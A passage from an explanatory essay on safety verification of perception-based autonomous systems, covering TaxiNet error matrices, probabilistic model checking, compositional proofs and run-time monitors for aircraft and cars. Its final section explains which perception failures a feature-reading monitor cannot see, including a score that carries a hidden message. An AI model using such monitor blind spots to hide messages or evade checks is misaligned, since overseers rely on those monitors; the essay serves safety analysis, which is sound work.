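These methods could replace much of the sampling for a fixed scene, such as a particular runway. But someone still has to test whether real images match the model, and a model built from summer photographs may not cover snow. Peper and colleagues propose checking the model of perception against data as part of the safety argument. Other researchers accept a bound that holds only with high probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets such a bound vary with the system's state.

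People also choose which conditions the contract covers. The landing contract that Li and colleagues report covers ambient brightness and sun angle. They analysed fog and rain separately, so the published map does not show whether an acceptable sun angle is still acceptable on a wet, reflective runway. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the conditions that matter most. If the experts leave one out, the contract may fail even if the proof is correct.

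An overseer can at least check whether the system stays within the conditions the contract covers. For the landing system, a clock and a map are enough to calculate the sun's angle, and a light meter can measure brightness. The aircraft could then abandon a landing in excluded conditions without relying on the perception module to detect its own errors.

Testing conformance requires the true value of each feature. The features in these studies are mostly distances, positions and angles, which a simulator or a motion-tracking system can supply precisely. The true value of "pedestrian present" is harder to establish because the feature has no formal definition. Someone has to decide whether it includes a child on a scooter, a road worker sitting in an open manhole or a person pushing a bicycle, as in the Tempe crash. An overseer should ask for the labelling rules along with the conformance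 figure, since a module can conform perfectly to labels that leave some people out.

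## Probability estimates from test data and run-time monitors

A perception contract supports a proof of safety only if every report stays within the contract's limit, and real perception modules sometimes exceed it. Engineers can instead estimate how likely an accident is from how often perception makes each kind of error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) estimates this probability for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways.

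### From test images to probabilities

TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the distances into five positions, from far left to far right, and the angles into three headings. Their steering policy fits in a small table, because it treats "left" and "far left" alike, and likewise on the right:

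| Reported position | Pointing left | Pointing straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right of centre | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

To avoid modelling the camera or the network, they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings and counted its reports. The result for headings is this confusion matrix:

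| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, when the aircraft is pointing straight, the probability of a "left" report is 2,139 / 7,035 = 30.4%. A second matrix does the same for positions. At each step, the model of the whole system draws a random report for the current state, applies the policy and moves the aircraft. A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in an unsafe state.

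### A two-state example

Suppose an aircraft on a taxiway is either centred or near the edge, and perception reports the wrong state 10% of the time in either state. The policy goes straight if the report is "centred" and turns towards the centre line if it is "near the edge". If the aircraft is centred, a turn takes it near the edge. If it is near the edge, a turn brings it back to the centre, but going straight takes it off the taxiway.

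| After step | Centred | Near the edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

Each row follows from the one before. At every step, 10% of the centred aircraft move to the edge, 10% of those at the edge leave the taxiway, and the rest end up centred.

The TaxiNet calculation works the same way with 15 states, one for each combination of position and heading. Starting on the centre line and pointing straight, the aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. The likeliest route is on the right:

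1. Wrong reports make the aircraft turn right (26.6%).
2. It is now right of centre and pointing right, but wrong reports make it go straight (19.9%).
3. It is now far right, and wrong reports make it go straight again (17.2%).

Multiplying these gives 0.91%. The matching route on the left has a probability of only about 0.006%, because TaxiNet recognizes left headings much better than right ones. The total chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps is about 0.9%, and nearly all of it comes from one weakness in perception. The policy is symmetrical, so reading it would not reveal this weakness.

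### Bright and dark conditions

These probabilities are averages over all the lighting conditions in the test images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and built a matrix for each set. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

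The kinds of error changed too. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, TaxiNet classified it correctly in 964 bright images and as "centred, pointing left" in 44. In the dark images, it was right 499 times and made that mistake 621 times. The mistake is dangerous because the policy responds by turning right.

Another common error in the dark is harmless. When the aircraft was left of centre and pointing straight, TaxiNet classified only 125 dark images correctly and labelled 765 as "centred, pointing left". The policy correctly turns right for either classification.

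Watson and colleagues then calculated the chance of exceeding the position or heading limits during two periods of 20 steps each:

| Light in the two periods | Starting centred and straight | Starting far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

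(The aircraft starts as described with a probability of at least 90%, and the calculation assumes the worst for the remainder.)

For an aircraft that starts well, the single matrix overstates the risk in bright light about tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute figures too literally, since the models are simplified, but the difference between the conditions is large enough to matter. An overseer who received only the combined figure would not know that the aircraft should probably stay parked after sunset.

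To combine periods, they calculate the chance of an error from each starting state (b) and the chances of ending in each of the other states (A) for each period. The chance of an error in either of two consecutive periods is then b₁ + A₁b₂. This is the two-state calculation again, with a whole period in place of a single step.

They also derive a limit for periods in an unknown order. Suppose that, from any acceptable mix of starting states, each period has an error probability of at most ε and leaves the surviving aircraft in another acceptable mix. The chance of an error in k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright periods alone, they proved this with ε at 1%, so the limit for ten periods is 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they used an ε of 30.6%, so the limit reaches 84% after five periods. The 84% limit is correct but too high to support a decision to use the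 system.

The same method can show where a system is fit for use. A simulated model race car that steers by lidar had a 34% chance of failure over four left turns and a 7% chance over four right turns. Its designers could reasonably restrict it to clockwise tracks until they improved its perception.

### Errors that are not random

All these calculations assume that, for a given true state, each report is drawn at random from the same probabilities, regardless of the previous report or what else is in the image. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the test images must represent the conditions of use and that those conditions must not change.

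Researchers state their assumptions less often than they should. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. They found that researchers often underspecify assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely state assumptions about neural networks.

The two-state example shows how much the assumption of random errors matters. Suppose perception is always wrong on the one trip in ten when the sun is low and always right on the others. The confusion matrix is unchanged, with 10% errors in both states. But every low-sun trip now ends off the taxiway after two steps:

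| | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 1% | 8% | about 16% |
| All errors on low-sun trips | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The random model understates the danger of short trips tenfold and overstates the danger of long ones. An overseer needs recordings of whole trips to find out which pattern is real, as she does for pedestrians whom the perception module misses repeatedly.

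Sorting distances into groups also makes errors repeat. An aircraft 1.7 metres right of the centre line and one 4.7 metres right both count as "right", although TaxiNet is presumably more likely to report the first as centred. If the first aircraft goes straight, it will still be at 1.7 metres when the camera takes the next image. Watson and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the error rates depend only on the group and the lighting.

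A module that errs selectively violates the assumption. As few as three consecutive harmful reports can take the aircraft off the taxiway. If perception gave those reports only when a particular sign was in view, the test images might not include the sign, and the matrix would then have zeros for the dangerous errors. Even if three of the 11,108 images did show the fault, they would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall error rate. The model checker would treat those errors as occurring at random along the whole taxiway, although they would all occur at the sign.

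### Uncertain probabilities and new conditions

Even when errors are random, a test set gives only estimates of their probabilities. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 images with a left heading as "right", but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Only 398 images showed the aircraft far left, so an error that never occurred in those images could have a rate of up to 0.75%.

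Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the chance of an accident, but their program could not get beyond three steps in two hours. To get that far, they left out the errors with a count of zero. Including those errors in a shorter calculation hardly changed the intervals.

Peper and colleagues replaced each probability in the model with an interval wide enough to contain the true value at a chosen confidence level. The model checker then searches for the worst combination of values within the intervals. This produces a *nested guarantee* that, with at least 95% confidence in the test data, each run is safe with a probability of at least p. The 95% covers the risk that the test data were misleading, and p covers the risk that a particular run goes wrong.

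The method was tested on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting a wall. With 200 reports from each of 576 positions, it could guarantee success in at least 69% of runs from the furthest corner. The vehicle succeeded in all 4,000 simulated runs under the same conditions. The guarantee was very conservative, partly because the worst values in all the intervals are unlikely to occur together.

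Peper and colleagues also tested whether a guarantee from one environment still applies in another:

1. Collect reports and true states in the new environment.
2. Use the counts to work out which error probabilities are plausible there.
3. For each position, calculate the chance that the new probabilities lie within the old intervals.
4. Take the median of these chances over all positions.

The median was between 65% and 78% in four datasets from the original environment and 0% in all ten datasets from environments with a large constant error in the reported target position. A cutoff of 50% would have detected every change without a false alarm. But these changes were easy to detect, since the success rate had fallen to about 50% or lower in all ten. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they could not classify them with confidence, so the experiment does not show whether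 the check can detect a gradual decline.

The median also hides local faults. Half of the positions, including the one beside the wall, could have low scores without affecting the median. Peper and colleagues chose it because positions with little data made the minimum unreliable, but an overseer should still ask for the scores at the most dangerous positions.

Wider intervals are more likely to contain the true probabilities in a new environment, but they also include worse values, which lowers the probability of safety that the model checker can guarantee.

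### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Testing a whole system takes a lot of time, and changing any component makes the results out of date. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets engineers use different evidence for each component. They can prove a component's contract in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, test it in simulation, or assume it based on outside evidence such as a manufacturer's specification.

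The main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy is guaranteed when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings.

When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading. If the radar and laser readings are both within 1 metre of the true distance, the median equals one of them or lies between them, so it is also within 1 metre. Even deliberate tampering with the camera's software, such as a backdoor, could not push the median outside that range.

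Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated scenes, so Vin and colleagues could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. These are the lower limits they obtained after eight hours, including a second example in which a drone flies along a wall:

| System | Scenes covered by proof | Whole-system testing | Combined evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
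| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For the braking system, combined evidence gave a better result in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours.

The tool combines the probabilities by assuming the worst case, in which distance errors and brake failures never occur together. If the distance is accurate in at least 95.6% of cases and the brakes work as expected in at least 99%, both hold in at least 95.6% + 99% − 100% = 94.6%. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, so two claims at 99.9% confidence give about 99.8%. This multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

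The final output is a tree that traces the overall claim back to each proof, test and assumption. An overseer can use it to see that the result for the braking system depends on the sensor makers' guarantees and on an assumed figure for the brakes. If a guarantee turns out to be wrong, she knows which conclusions to withdraw.

Neither example includes a real vision network. The simulated camera takes the true distance and adds a small random error, so the experiments show how to combine evidence about perception but don't provide any such evidence. Vin and colleagues also leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

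Writing the proofs may become less of an obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the braking system by hand, but Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof and rejects invalid ones, but people still have to make sure that the contracts express what they want.

### Monitors derived from a safety proof

All these methods estimate risk before the system is used. A run-time monitor checks the system while it operates and triggers a safe response, such as stopping, when something is wrong. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives such a monitor from the policy and the aircraft's dynamics, without using any images.

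They start by allowing perception to report anything at any time. A program then works out which sequences of reports would take the aircraft past its limits, and the monitor stops the system before it acts on a report that would complete one. They used a coarser model of the TaxiNet system with only three positions: left, centre and right. Here is how the monitor handles one sequence:

1. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight.
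2. The report is "centre, pointing left", so the policy turns right. The monitor allows this, since one wrong turn is not yet dangerous.
3. The aircraft must now be on the right and pointing right, so only a left turn is safe.
4. The next report is "centre, pointing straight". The policy would go straight and leave the taxiway, so the monitor stops the system.

The monitor never receives the aircraft's true position but can calculate it from where the aircraft started, which action follows from each report and how each action moves the aircraft. Within the model, it therefore catches every dangerous report and raises no false alarms. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a slippery surface could move the aircraft in a way the monitor does not account for, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

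The monitor is small enough to read. It has 7 states, compared with 99 for the policy and dynamics together. With 101 positions, the monitor has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the policy and dynamics.

A readable policy makes this kind of monitor possible but does not improve perception. With the error rates measured for TaxiNet, the monitor would stop the aircraft within two steps about 7.7% of the time. Over long runs, the chance of a stop approaches 100%, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Frequent stops are inconvenient during taxiing, and stopping is not an option for an aircraft about to land.

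The same analysis produces requirements for perception. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three of the nine possible reports lead to the necessary left turn. Given the measured error rates, TaxiNet reports both features correctly only about 31% of the time in this state, but it gives one of the three safe reports about 74% of the time. Boeing uses requirements like these to help decide what the network has to achieve.

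### Detectors of unfamiliar and unreliable input

Other monitors look for signs that perception is about to fail. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors that examine the input image, the activity inside the network or the network's output. For example, an input monitor can learn to compress and redraw the training images, then flag any new image that it redraws badly.

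A network may correctly recognize a pedestrian in snow that it never encountered in training, and it may miss one in ordinary daylight. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge monitors by how well they catch wrong reports rather than how well they detect unfamiliar input. Monitors based on the network's output scores have shown promise at detecting unfamiliar input but seem to do worse at detecting errors. Published results also conflict. In an earlier comparison, Ferreira's group found that several methods performed poorly despite good results in the original papers.

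Păsăreanu and colleagues measured one such monitor on TaxiNet. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they looked for patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied bad estimates, meaning errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If one of these patterns appears in use, the system discards the image and takes another. Their counts for headings give these rates:

| TaxiNet's reported heading | Images | Rejected by the monitor |
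|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3,333 | 1,143 (34%) |
| Correct | 7,775 | 840 (11%) |

The monitor missed about two-thirds of the wrong headings, but it still reduces the calculated chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps from about 0.9% to 0.4%. Its true false-alarm rate may be below 11%, because some of the 840 images could have had a bad position estimate or an angle error too small to change the reported heading.

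That improvement again depends on the errors being random. The system gives up only after ten rejected images in a row. In the model, each new image has an 82.1% chance of passing, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If low sun caused the first rejection, it would probably affect the next nine images too, and the system would give up far more often than the model predicts.

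A second image also does not help when the module has no correct label to give. Ferreira and colleagues mention a dog crossing the road in front of a vehicle whose network has no category for dogs. More images will not produce the right label, so the right response to such an alarm is to slow down or stop.

### Failures that reported features cannot reveal

A monitor that reads only the reported features gives the same output whenever it receives the same reports. It therefore cannot detect a failure when the same reports would be normal in another situation. The TaxiNet monitor avoids this problem because the aircraft's actions determine its position. This would not work for a car's reports about pedestrians, because the car's actions do not determine where they are.

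| Failure | Situation that would produce the same reports |
|---|---|
| Perception never detects a pedestrian | an empty road |
| Perception reports a pedestrian as a red light | a red light |
| Perception reports a stationary obstacle 8 metres too far away | an obstacle 8 metres further on |
| A pedestrian score also carries a hidden message | a pedestrian who is slightly easier or harder to see |

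Some perception errors can be detected at run time. If perception reports every distance 20% too long, the reported distance to a stationary obstacle falls by 2.4 metres each time the car travels 2 metres, and a monitor that also reads the speedometer could detect the mismatch. With a constant error of 8 metres, the reported distance falls by exactly 2 metres, so the monitor has no mismatch to detect before the car hits the obstacle.

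A run-time monitor can catch inconsistent reports more easily than reports that are consistently wrong. In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing its label for the woman in the road, and a monitor could have slowed the car after the second or third change without needing the correct label. But if the software had steadily labelled her "other" and reported her as stationary beside the lane, the same monitor would not have slowed the car.

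To detect the failures in the table, a monitor needs information beyond the reported features, such as the image itself, an independent sensor or a map. For example, if perception reports a person as a red light on a stretch of road where the map shows no traffic lights, the monitor can slow the car because of the mismatch, even without detecting the person.
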